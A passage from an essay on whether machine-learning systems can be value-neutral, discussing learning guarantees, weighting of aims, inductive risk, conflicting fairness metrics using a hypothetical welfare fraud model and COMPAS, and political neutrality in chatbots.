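Here $h$ is a candidate model and $n$ is the number of training cases. The engineer ultimately wants a low $L(h)$, the probability that $h$ will be wrong about a new case. Nobody can observe $L(h)$ directly, and a model might do well on the training data by luck.

Statistical learning theory puts a limit on that luck. It assumes that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same source, but the source itself can be anything. For a class $H$ with a finite number of candidates, $|H|$, a standard result is that the following number of cases is enough:

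$$n \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

With that many cases, the chosen model's true error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof starts from the fact that, given enough cases, any one model's training error is very likely to be close to its true error. More candidates mean more chances for a bad one to look good by accident, so the engineer needs more data. To be 95% sure of coming within five percentage points of the best, about 8,500 cases are enough for 1,000 candidates and about 14,000 for a million.

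This gives a reason for simplicity that has nothing to do with the status quo, since limiting the class of models is what makes the guarantee about accuracy possible. The guarantee also explains how some learning rules can be better than others despite the no-free-lunch theorems. The rule is guaranteed only to come close to the best model in the class, even if all of them are bad. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, the justification is relative to a model, which the engineer has to supply.

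The guarantee depends on new requests coming from the same source as the old ones, which will no longer be true if claimants learn what a fraud model looks for and change their behaviour. Sterkenburg notes that theorists often assume a common source partly because it simplifies the mathematics. He also acknowledges that modern neural networks have too many adjustable numbers to be a good choice under the classical theory, yet often do well on new cases, for reasons that theorists don't fully understand.

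His main example is an older and smaller network. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits, using zip codes on mail from the post office in Buffalo, New York. They designed it around what they knew about shapes. A detector that finds a certain stroke in one corner of an image should be useful in the other corners too, and a digit that moves slightly to the left is still the same digit. Neither assumption depends on a political opinion. Building them in left the network with fewer adjustable numbers, and LeCun and colleagues explicitly cited the theory as a reason for doing so.

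But knowledge of digits did not settle every choice. The team wanted few mistakes, but their training method needed a measure that changes smoothly, which a count of mistakes does not, so they used the average squared error. They also had to pick the network's starting values and decide that Buffalo's mail was representative enough. Some of the network's errors came from handwriting styles missing from the training data. Sterkenburg concludes that engineers have both epistemic and non-epistemic reasons for their designs, and that it's a mistake to reduce the epistemic reasons to non-epistemic ones.

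He leaves open whether convenience and computing costs belong with the social and ethical values Johnson has in mind. The question has little practical importance for a digit reader, but it may matter in a welfare system. Suppose two fraud models are right equally often but flag different people, and DWP picks the one that is cheaper to run. Cost then determines which claimants wait for their money, even though nobody wanted that.

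Sterkenburg also concedes that he found no clearly social values partly because he looked only at the learning step. The choice of loss function, for example, belongs both to that step and to the earlier decision about what problem to solve. Buchholz argues, however, that in certain settings engineers can decide without appealing to non-epistemic values how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand.

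Johnson and Dotan are therefore right that data leave choices open, but knowledge of the subject can settle many of them. The accuracy guarantee applies only after someone has decided what counts as an error. That decision was easy for the digit reader, because almost everyone agrees on what a 7 is, but it is much harder for a search engine or a university admissions system. This difficulty is the basis of a different argument that neutrality is impossible.

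### Aims with more than one dimension

Phillips-Brown asks whether Jack, who has a quick wit, is more intelligent than Nashid, who is better at mathematics. The answer depends on how much weight each ability gets, and nothing in the idea of intelligence determines that. Even perfect measurements of both abilities would therefore not answer the question.

He argues that relevance works the same way. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane", and there are two candidate pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form and also covers forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, a little-known storm. The other covers the science only briefly but includes tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information about hurricanes themselves, but the second covers a much more widely discussed storm, and tornadoes are more like hurricanes than forest fires are.

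Some invented numbers show how much depends on the weights. Say the first page scores 9 out of 10 for information and 2 for popularity, while the second scores 4 and 8. If information has weight $w$ and popularity has the rest, the totals are:

$$\text{first page} = 9w + 2(1-w), \qquad \text{second page} = 4w + 8(1-w)$$

With equal weights, the second page wins 6 to 5.5. If $w$ rises to 0.6, the first page wins 6.2 to 5.6. Neither the facts about hurricanes and web pages nor the aim of giving relevant results makes 0.6 more correct than 0.5. But the search engine has to put one page on top, so it needs a weighting, and that choice has to rest on a value other than relevance. The search engine is therefore not neutral by Phillips-Brown's definition.

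Universities that rank applicants by ability face the same difficulty. So do courts that use a single score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime and the risk that they won't turn up for trial. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit another crime and another is slightly more likely to miss trial, the two aims don't determine who should score higher. An aim can also leave a threshold open. A foster-care agency may want to know which children would be at high risk of abuse if they went home, but "high risk" could mean 10%, 20% or 50%.

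DWP's stated aim, to find requests with a high risk of fraud, has a similar gap. Suppose a £1,000 request has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and a £200 request has a 30% chance. The £200 request is more likely to be fraudulent, but the £1,000 request has the larger expected loss (£100 compared with £60), so either could count as the higher risk.

Better data would not answer this argument, because it relies on the claim that some options cannot be ranked until someone chooses weights. Phillips-Brown acknowledges that some philosophers reject this claim. They think there is always a fact about which of two things is more relevant or more intelligent, or that the two are exactly equal. He needs the claim to hold only in some cases, which seems a modest requirement. His conclusion also allows exceptions, and a digit reader might well be one.

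#### Could the user's purpose fix the weights?

One objection is that relevance always depends on what the searcher wants. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know about Sutton's character, but Sutton talked about where to find cash. If both had typed the question into a search engine, different pages would have been relevant to each. Perhaps a search engine given the purpose of every search would need no outside values.

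Phillips-Brown agrees that some purposes fix the weights completely, but others do not. A child who has just heard about hurricanes and is curious about them has no particular question in mind, so the child's purpose in searching doesn't settle how to weigh popularity against detail. He suspects many searches are partly like this.

An organisation can also make its aim more precise. DWP could announce that it wants to prevent the largest possible loss per review, and the £1,000 request would then come first. The model could be neutral relative to that narrower aim. But officials would have made the value choice when they wrote the aim, and a claimant who disagreed with it would have just as much reason to object.

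#### Is it neutral to choose at random?

Another suggestion is to choose the weights by lottery. A lottery is impartial, and people often consider it the fairest way to decide between options that nobody can rank.

Phillips-Brown replies with an example about a newspaper. Two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, and the newspaper has room to interview only one of them. It decides to choose at random, but could do so in at least two ways. It could draw one of the six names, or it could toss a coin to choose the party and then draw a name from that party's candidates.

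| Method | Chance for each Democrat | Chance for each Republican | Chance that a Democrat is interviewed | Chance that a Republican is interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one of six names | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Choose the party first | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the newspaper draws one of the six names at random, it treats the candidates alike, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first tosses a coin to choose the party, it treats the parties alike, but each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican. No lottery can do both, because giving all six candidates equal chances gives the two Democrats a combined chance of one third, not one half. The newspaper could also draw lots by sex or race, which would produce different chances again.

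So someone has to decide what should get an equal chance in the lottery before anyone draws a name. The same problem arose with the cubes, where making every length equally likely made some volumes likelier than others. A search engine that picked its weights at random would need a list of possible weights and a probability for each, and neither can be derived from the aim of relevance.

### Overriding an aim and completing it

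Phillips-Brown thinks that many complaints about outside values in search engines remain valid even if such values are always involved, because an outside value can play two quite different roles.

A value choice can override a system's stated aim, as when a search engine meant to rank pages by relevance puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one for some other reason. Suppose a newspaper has exposed a scandal about a politician, and a search engine's operators push the article down the results because they support her party. They could have ranked it by relevance instead. Google could likewise have avoided favouring its own shopping service, as the EU described it. Because overriding the aim is avoidable, operators can't excuse it by saying that no search engine is neutral.

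The clearest evidence that a system overrode relevance is a page that ranks below another despite being at least as good on every dimension of relevance and better on one. No choice of weights could produce that order, so either the system made a mistake or something other than relevance pushed the page down. If each page is better on some dimension, an auditor cannot tell from the order alone whether the system overrode relevance, because some set of weights might justify that order.

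Overriding an aim is sometimes right. In December 2016, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. Google defended the ranking by saying that its algorithms calculate relevance, and a page that answers a question falsely can still be relevant to it. The company later stopped ranking the page highly. If a search engine aims only at relevance, that change would let truth override the aim and so be a departure from neutrality, but it would not be one if the aim were results that are both relevant and true. Phillips-Brown concludes that this kind of bias is worth avoiding only to the extent that the aim is worth pursuing.

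An outside value can also settle what the aim leaves open, such as how much popularity should count. Phillips-Brown calls this complementing the aim. Since some value has to settle these questions, it makes no sense to object that one was used, though people can still object to which one it was. He suggests asking whether that value is a legitimate basis for the choice and what results it will lead to.

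For example, an operator might choose a set of weights because they need less computing power. Suppose these weights favour popular pages, and Black-owned businesses tend to be less popular than white-owned ones. The weights would then rank Black-owned businesses lower. The owners could accept that every search engine relies on outside values and still ask why the operator should choose the weights by their computing costs.

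## Error costs and fairness measures that conflict

Even with a precisely worded aim and good records, a fraud model will make mistakes, and someone has to decide which kind to risk. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives a well-known argument, based on this risk, that science cannot be free of values.

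Rudner thought the usual arguments for that conclusion were weak. They rested on the fact that scientists choose their problems and have ordinary human preferences, but a defender of value-free science can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science, and that a perfect scientist would put preferences aside. Rudner argued instead that even a perfect scientist has to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone should be much surer before declaring that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable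 chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Johnson gives a machine-learning version. For a program that detects people, 75% accuracy can be acceptable if it only switches on the lights in an office, but it should be nearly perfect in a self-driving car.

### From two costs to a threshold

Rudner gave no formula, but decision theory supplies one. Suppose a model correctly gives a benefit request a probability $p$ of being fraudulent. If officials flag the request, they make a mistake with probability $1-p$, and the false alarm costs $C_F$. If they leave it alone, they make a mistake with probability $p$, and the missed fraud costs $C_M$. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

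$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The threshold is therefore the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false alarm, officials should flag every request with more than a 1/(1+4) = 20% chance of being fraudulent. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4/(4+1) = 80%. Two officials who agree that a request has a 50% chance of being fraudulent could still disagree about whether to flag it.

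The formula also gives the relative error costs implied by a chosen threshold. A foster-care agency that counts a 10% chance of abuse as "high risk" treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it raised the threshold to 50%, it would be treating the two as equally bad.

In *Inductive risk*, Dressel derives a more general threshold by comparing all four possible outcomes, including the correct decisions. The cost of missing a fraud is then how much worse it is to miss it than to catch it. If investigators rarely recover any money from the frauds they catch, that difference is small and the threshold should be higher. The cost of a false alarm also varies between people. A day's delay may hardly matter to a claimant with savings but matters a lot to one who has no money for food. A single threshold for everybody has to average over these different costs.

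Developers can also include the costs of errors in training. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, uses the example of a bank that wants a program to sort loan applicants into low and high risk. The program can turn away a good customer or accept a bad one. A bank that wants to take financial risks will mind the first error more, and a cautious bank will mind the second more. The developer enters a cost for each error, and different costs produce different models from the same training data. Records of past loans can show how often each error happens, but not how much the bank should mind it. Karaca calls choices like setting these costs "epistemically unforced" because the evidence gives no decisive reason to prefer one option.

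Many developers never set these costs, and their programs minimise the number of errors. That is also a choice, because it gives every error the same weight. Karaca does not quite say that equal weighting is a value judgment, but this seems to follow from his argument. In cancer screening, equal weights would count a missed tumour the same as an unnecessary follow-up test. They also produce strange results when the condition is rare. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99% of the time. In the welfare case, equal costs give a threshold of 50%, so officials would review a request only if it was more likely than not to be fraudulent.

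Karaca thinks that developers should find out how much risk the intended users of a model can tolerate. But the intended user of the loan program is the bank, and a good customer it turns away suffers much of the harm from that error. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, adds that people harmed by such systems have to prove the algorithm wrong, although they have much less information than the company that built it.

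### Could scientists just report probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) granted Rudner's claim that nobody can accept a hypothesis without a value judgment, but concluded from it that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. In his view, scientists should work out how probable hypotheses are and let other people decide what to do.

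In Jeffrey's example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus, which makes it probable that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If the laboratory declared the batch safe or unsafe, it would have to choose one threshold for both decisions, whereas reporting the probability lets the doctor and the vet each apply their own. Jeffrey thought the problem was worse for scientific laws, because people use them in so many decisions that there is no single answer to how bad an error would be. He claimed only that Rudner's argument led to this position, not that the position was fully satisfactory.

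Many AI systems seem to follow Jeffrey's advice. COMPAS, a program that American courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Johnson notes that a guide from its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), places the score in the first of five steps and leaves the interpretation and planning to the people handling the case. A judge could use the same score to decide on bail or who should get help to stay out of trouble, and on Jeffrey's view, the ethical judgments belong to the judge.

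Rudner had anticipated this reply. To determine that a hypothesis has probability $p$, he said, is to accept the further hypothesis that its probability is $p$. The scientist could be wrong about that too, and so must again decide how sure to be before accepting it. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so the scientist hasn't accepted anything. Johnson suggests that this defence may suit computers better than people, since a program might come closer to an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities. But she points out that most machine-learning programs then classify things, which requires a threshold.

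Rudner's answer is correct, but it does not show that the value judgment makes much difference. If a model reports a 23% chance of fraud and the right figure is 24%, very few decisions will change. Larger errors usually come from choices made before the calculation, and Douglas (2000) extended the argument to these choices in *Inductive risk and values in science*. Her example was studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue from exposed rats showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks unnecessary regulation, and leaving them out risks cancers in people. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologists classified them.

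The training records for DWP's model also include borderline cases. A doubtful request may be recorded as fraud if one employee refuses it, but it would be recorded as honest if a more lenient colleague had paid it. A reported fraud probability of 23% therefore depends partly on how strict the staff were, and the official who chooses the threshold cannot undo that.

Karaca goes further and argues that developers must judge the costs of errors while they are building a model. This argument applies fully only when they train the model with those costs. They can instead train it to estimate probabilities and leave the threshold to the user, roughly as Jeffrey wanted. Karaca agrees with Jeffrey about part of the testing. He says that counting how often a model's predictions match the test labels requires no social values, but that deciding whether the match is good enough does.

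Philosophers disagree about how much of Rudner's argument holds up. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack it but tries to repair it for scientists who advise governments, because they must put their results into some particular form. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some versions of the argument fail but maintain that research involves trade-offs that formal methods cannot resolve. Dressel argues that a perfect scientist could ignore harms outside science, much as a funding agency may ignore what a rejection does to an applicant's career. In his view, inductive risk does not force scientists to use ethical values, though sometimes they should.

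A welfare department needs a threshold even if its statisticians do not, because it has to pay, refuse or review each request.

### Four fairness tests for one welfare model

People who agree on the cost of each error must still decide who should suffer from the errors. Suppose a fraud model scores 1,000 claimants in each of two groups. The base rate of fraud (the share of claimants who are fraudulent) is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. These invented rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. In both groups, 60% of the people the model flags are fraudulent, and the model misses 40% of the fraudulent claimants.

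| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Fraudulent but missed | 200 | 120 |
| Honest but flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Honest and left alone | 300 | 580 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If an auditor tested whether flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, the model would pass, since 60% are correct in each. It would also pass a test of whether it misses the same share of fraud in each group.

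But it would fail a test of equal false-alarm rates. It flags 200 of the 500 honest claimants in group A (40%) and 120 of the 700 in group B (17%), so an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

The model would also fail the four-fifths rule that DWP's analysts used. American agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to screen hiring procedures for discrimination. Their version compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, which here is not being flagged. The model leaves 50% of group A and 70% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.71, which is below the limit of 0.8.

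The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016) why the false-alarm rates come apart. Let $p$ be the base rate, $v$ the share of flags that are correct, and $m$ the share of true cases that the model misses. In a group of $N$ people there are $pN$ true cases, and the model catches $p(1-m)N$ of them. For every $v$ correct flags there are $1-v$ wrong ones, so the number of false alarms is the number of correct flags times $(1-v)/v$. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ honest people gives

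$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

For the two groups, this works out as

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 0.6 = 0.40 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 0.6 \approx 0.17$$

The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. It can arise even if no one intended it and the records are perfect.

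Officials could equalise the false-alarm rates, but they would have to give up something else. Lowering group A's rate to 17% while keeping 60% of its flags correct would mean missing 74% of the fraud in that group. Alternatively, officials could let group B's rate rise to 40% without catching any more fraud there. That would put another 160 honest people under suspicion, and only 39% of the flags in group B would be correct.

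Counting how many tests a system passes doesn't resolve the conflict either. A lottery that flagged 40% of all claimants would be useless for finding fraud, yet it would pass three of the four tests. In both groups, it would have a false-alarm rate of 40%, miss 60% of the fraud, and leave 60% of claimants unflagged. It would fail only on trustworthiness, since 50% of its flags would be correct in group A and 30% in group B.

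An auditor applying the four-fifths rule must also choose whether to compare groups' rates of the favourable outcome or the unfavourable one. If a model flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, it fails on rates of being flagged, because the first group is twice as likely to be flagged, which is far outside the permitted range. The same model passes on rates of not being flagged, which are 98% and 99%, a ratio of 0.99. DWP compared rates of being flagged, which is the stricter method when flags are rare.

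### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known conflict between these tests began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

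| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rearrested, but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the first two rows and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the third row. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) recounts ProPublica's answer that this was not enough for people in the group the program was more likely to misclassify.

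Both sides' figures were correct, and Chouldechova's formula explains most of the disagreement. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Across all defendants, about 61% of those with medium or high scores were rearrested, and about 37% of those rearrested had received low scores. If those last two figures had been the same for both races, the false-alarm rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the actual 21.

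But the formula takes the base rates as given, and these counted arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% partly reflects policing. Johnson describes how the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum responded by designing risk predictions with the same distribution for Black and white defendants. They chose this norm because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, and they left policymakers and ethicists to evaluate the choice. Johnson doubts that the approach works for every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so giving both sexes the same distribution of scores would probably be a mistake. COMPAS also had a problem with how it scored women, since ProPublica found that they were 19.4% more likely to get a higher score than men when other factors were equal.

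Johnson thinks that people who want equal false-alarm rates are in effect repeating Rudner's argument, because they believe that wrongly labelling a Black defendant as dangerous does so much harm that a court should be surer before applying the label. She cites the philosopher Clinton Castro's point that the American criminal justice system already harms Black people disproportionately. Suppose a miss has a cost of 4 for both groups, but a false alarm has a cost of 1 for white defendants and 2 for Black defendants. The threshold formula then gives 1/(1+4) = 20% for white defendants and 2/(2+4) = 33% for Black defendants. If two defendants each had a 25% risk, a court would label the white defendant dangerous but not the Black defendant, because of their race. Some people would call that fair because the harm is different, and others would call it discrimination.

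Defenders of COMPAS also appeal to the risk of error, arguing that judges would probably make more biased decisions without the program. Johnson notes that the mathematics applies to human decisions too, so a judge who relied on intuition would face the same conflict between fairness measures. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designing such tools involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do.

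The benefit of a fair score depends on how judges use it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an appeal by a man named Loomis, who had received a high COMPAS score and a harsh sentence. The court reasoned that the score was only supplementary information, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But Pruss cites studies from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to override a low score and set harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black, a disparity that an audit of the scores alone would miss.

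Pruss also identifies a value choice that none of the four tests would detect. A court that sentences people according to their predicted future crimes assumes that the purpose of punishment is to control crime. If the purpose is instead to give people what they deserve for past conduct, even a perfectly accurate score is the wrong basis for a sentence.

### When the measures can agree

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that risk scores can exactly meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The first condition is calibration, which means that among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% in each group should turn out to be true cases. The other two are that the groups should have the same average score among people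 who are true cases, and the same average score among people who are not.

The core of the proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate $p$. If $x$ is the average score of the people who are not true cases and $y$ is the average score of those who are, then

$$p = (1-p)\,x + p\,y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

Suppose two groups have the same $x$ and $y$ but different base rates. The second equation can then hold for both only if $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. This would require perfect prediction, with every true case scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

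Chouldechova's formula allows a slightly wider exception for a system that only flags people or leaves them alone. If every flag is correct, the middle factor is zero, so the false-alarm rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a system could miss 40% of the true cases in each group and still satisfy all three error measures, though it could fail the four-fifths rule.

#### Is approximate fairness enough?

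The theorem concerns exact equality, which few auditors demand. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions, but an auditor might accept a looser match. Suppose officials could make the welfare model flag people less readily in group A and more readily in group B, so that it flagged 270 fraudulent and 155 honest claimants in A, and 192 fraudulent and 147 honest claimants in B.

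| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are correct | 60% | 60% | 64% | 57% |
| Fraud missed | 40% | 40% | 46% | 36% |
| Honest claimants flagged | 40% | 17% | 31% | 21% |
| Claimants left unflagged | 50% | 70% | 57.5% | 66.1% |

Every gap is now ten percentage points or less, and the four-fifths ratio has risen from 0.71 to a passing 0.87. The model still makes 640 errors in total. Using real data, *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) similarly found that many models could satisfy supposedly incompatible fairness measures when small differences between groups were allowed.

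This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes fairness hopeless, but it leaves officials with two decisions. If the model originally had one threshold, they must decide whether to accept two, which means flagging some people in group B with scores that would have cleared them in group A. They must also decide whether ten points is close enough.

How large a disparity looks also depends on whether the auditor measures it as a difference or a ratio. With more realistic base rates of 5% and 3%, and everything else as in the original example, the false-alarm rates would be 2.1% and 1.2%. They would differ by less than one percentage point, but an honest person in the first group would be 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

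#### Are all the measures about fairness?

Another reply is that a conflict between measures matters only if fairness requires each of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness does not require most of them. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to rooms. A program predicts heads for every coin that is more likely than not to land heads.

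Suppose one room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while another has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Of the ten coins that land tails in each room, the program will have predicted heads for about one in the first room and about four in the second. The false-alarm rates are 10% and 40%, yet it is hard to see how the program has treated anyone unfairly, because it used the right chance for every coin and the same threshold for everyone. Hedden concludes that, of the measures he considers, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

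The example shows that unequal false-alarm rates alone do not prove unfairness. But nobody could have known more about the coins, whereas a fraud model's predictions may be less certain for one group because the department keeps worse records on it. The department could improve those records, and people in that group would have a fair complaint if it didn't. An auditor who finds a gap therefore has reason to investigate its cause before deciding whether the model is unfair.

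Calibration is also less reassuring than it may sound, because a score is calibrated only for the label it predicts. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was roughly calibrated for spending but underestimated how ill Black patients were.

### The auditor's own threshold

An auditor who tests a system for bias also accepts or rejects a hypothesis, and can err by accusing a system that treats both groups alike or by clearing one that does not. Rudner noted that statisticians commonly use significance levels of 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and he quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about them. At the 5% level, an auditor who tests unbiased systems will wrongly find bias in about one test out of twenty.

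A stricter significance level protects a system's owners from false accusations but makes an audit more likely to miss harm to the people the system judges. Suppose a model flags 10% of the honest claimants in one group and 15% in another, and an auditor checks 200 honest claimants from each. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false accusation, the audit will miss the difference about two-thirds of the time. If the auditor accepts a 20% chance, the audit will miss it about 40% of the time.

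With 2,000 claimants from each group, the auditor would almost always find this gap, even at the 5% level. More data reduces both kinds of error here, so a small sample makes the choice harder. But with enough data, trivial differences become statistically significant too. With 20,000 people in each group, a difference between 10% and 11% would easily be significant. The auditor would then have to decide how large a difference must be to matter, which is why DWP's analysts used the four-fifths rule as well as a significance test.

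Checking many groups makes false accusations more likely. An auditor who runs twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level on a system with no bias can expect one to look like bias. The auditor can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each comparison, but will then miss more real differences.

The formula for the welfare model's threshold also applies to the auditor. If missing a real bias is four times as bad as making a false accusation, the auditor should report bias whenever its probability is above 20%. If a false accusation is four times as bad as missing a real bias, the auditor should report it only when the probability is above 80%. A department has reason to prefer the higher threshold because it would have to retrain or withdraw its model, and claimants have reason to prefer the lower one because the model might wrongly delay their payments. DWP's own analysts set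 the thresholds in its audit.

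## Political neutrality in language models

If someone asks a chatbot whether voting should be compulsory, no later event will show which answer was correct, whereas DWP can at least compare a fraud prediction with what its staff later decide. An auditor testing the chatbot's answer for bias first has to say what a neutral answer would be. Political philosophers have argued about neutrality for decades, mostly as a question about how governments should treat citizens with different religions and ways of life.

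### Intention, justification and effect

Suppose a state requires schools to teach children their legal rights, including the right to leave a religion. The state is neutral in intention if it isn't trying to help or harm any religion. It is neutral in justification if its reasons for the lessons, such as "future citizens need to know the law", don't assume that one way of life is better than another. It is neutral in effect only if the lessons leave every religion as strong as it would otherwise have been. They probably won't, because some strict communities will lose members who learn that they are free to leave.

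In 1993, the American philosopher John Rawls discussed neutrality of intention, which he called neutrality of aim. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes his formula that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is roughly a person's whole view of what is right and what makes a life good. Rawls thought that neutrality of effect was impossible because, as Dai and Xiao (2025) summarise in *Embracing Contradiction*, schools and similar institutions inevitably change the social climate, and trying to counteract this is futile. For example, if the state compensated communities that lost members, the payments would also influence how people chose to live.

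The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejected neutrality as a principle for governments and thought that no state could be neutral about which ideals people will come to hold. But he also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on that remark.

They argue that the same principles apply to AI developers. The comparison is imperfect, since people can stop using a chatbot much more easily than they can leave a country. The three senses of neutrality are still useful, because a developer could have no wish to help any party and good impartial reasons for every instruction it gives its chatbot, yet the chatbot's answers could still shift votes.

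### Is political neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as favouring no political viewpoint over another. They argue that no AI system can achieve it, partly for reasons unrelated to technology.

The political centre is also a position. If one party wants a top tax rate of 30% and another wants 50%, a chatbot that recommends 40% sides with people who want 40%. A chatbot can avoid this by explaining the case for 30% and the case for 50% without recommending a rate. Its developer still has to decide which proposals deserve an explanation, and may leave out a proposal for 70%.

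Fisher and colleagues also argue that silence favours the stronger side, as when a country's neutrality in a war benefits the more powerful nation. Whether this is true of a chatbot depends on what its silence is compared with. If a chatbot refuses to write campaign speeches for anyone, the refusal changes nothing compared with a world without chatbots, but compared with a world in which the chatbot helps every candidate, it does more harm to those who can't afford a speechwriter than to those who can. So silence can favour the stronger side, but Rawls had already given up on equal effects as a requirement of neutrality.

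They add, correctly, that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, as Rawls accepted. But a value can support neutrality between two sides without favouring either. A debate chair who gives each speaker five minutes relies on the belief that both deserve a hearing, and can still be neutral between them. Someone who thinks one speaker should never have been invited will reject that belief, and the chair has no neutral answer to that person. Phillips-Brown would call the chair's position local neutrality.

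Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can verify neutrality, because an action's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. This seems too pessimistic for chatbots. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question about two parties thousands of times and compare the answers. Researchers can also measure effects by asking people about their opinions before and after they use a chatbot. Fisher and colleagues themselves cite studies in which biased models influenced users' political opinions and decisions.

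Their technical reasons are that training data and human raters introduce bias, and that chatbots choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a slanted answer. On Kelly's account, those random slips are errors, not bias. Biased data is a more serious problem, since even the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained to favor true statements leaned left. Developers don't yet know how to remove such a lean completely, but that doesn't prove it is impossible.

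The argument therefore succeeds against neutrality of effect and neutrality about everything. It is much weaker against neutrality of justification, which Fisher and colleagues concede may be possible for people who accept that it depends on values such as tolerance.

A chatbot would be neutral in justification if its developer could defend every rule it is given without assuming that one side of a political dispute is right. "Report the certified election result" passes this test, even though it hurts a candidate who denies losing. "Leave out arguments for a flat tax, because flat taxes are unjust" fails it.

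Many rules can be justified neutrally. A developer could give every party equal space because voters should be able to hear all of them. It could also give parties space in proportion to their votes, because most readers want to know about the parties likely to govern. Neither reason assumes that any party is right, but a small party does much better under the first rule. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer's stated reason was the real one. Neutrality of justification is attainable, but it leaves the developer with value choices like those in Phillips-Brown's search engine.

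### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques that each provide part of what people want from neutrality. Four of them apply to a single answer, and the table illustrates these four with the question "Should voting be compulsory?"

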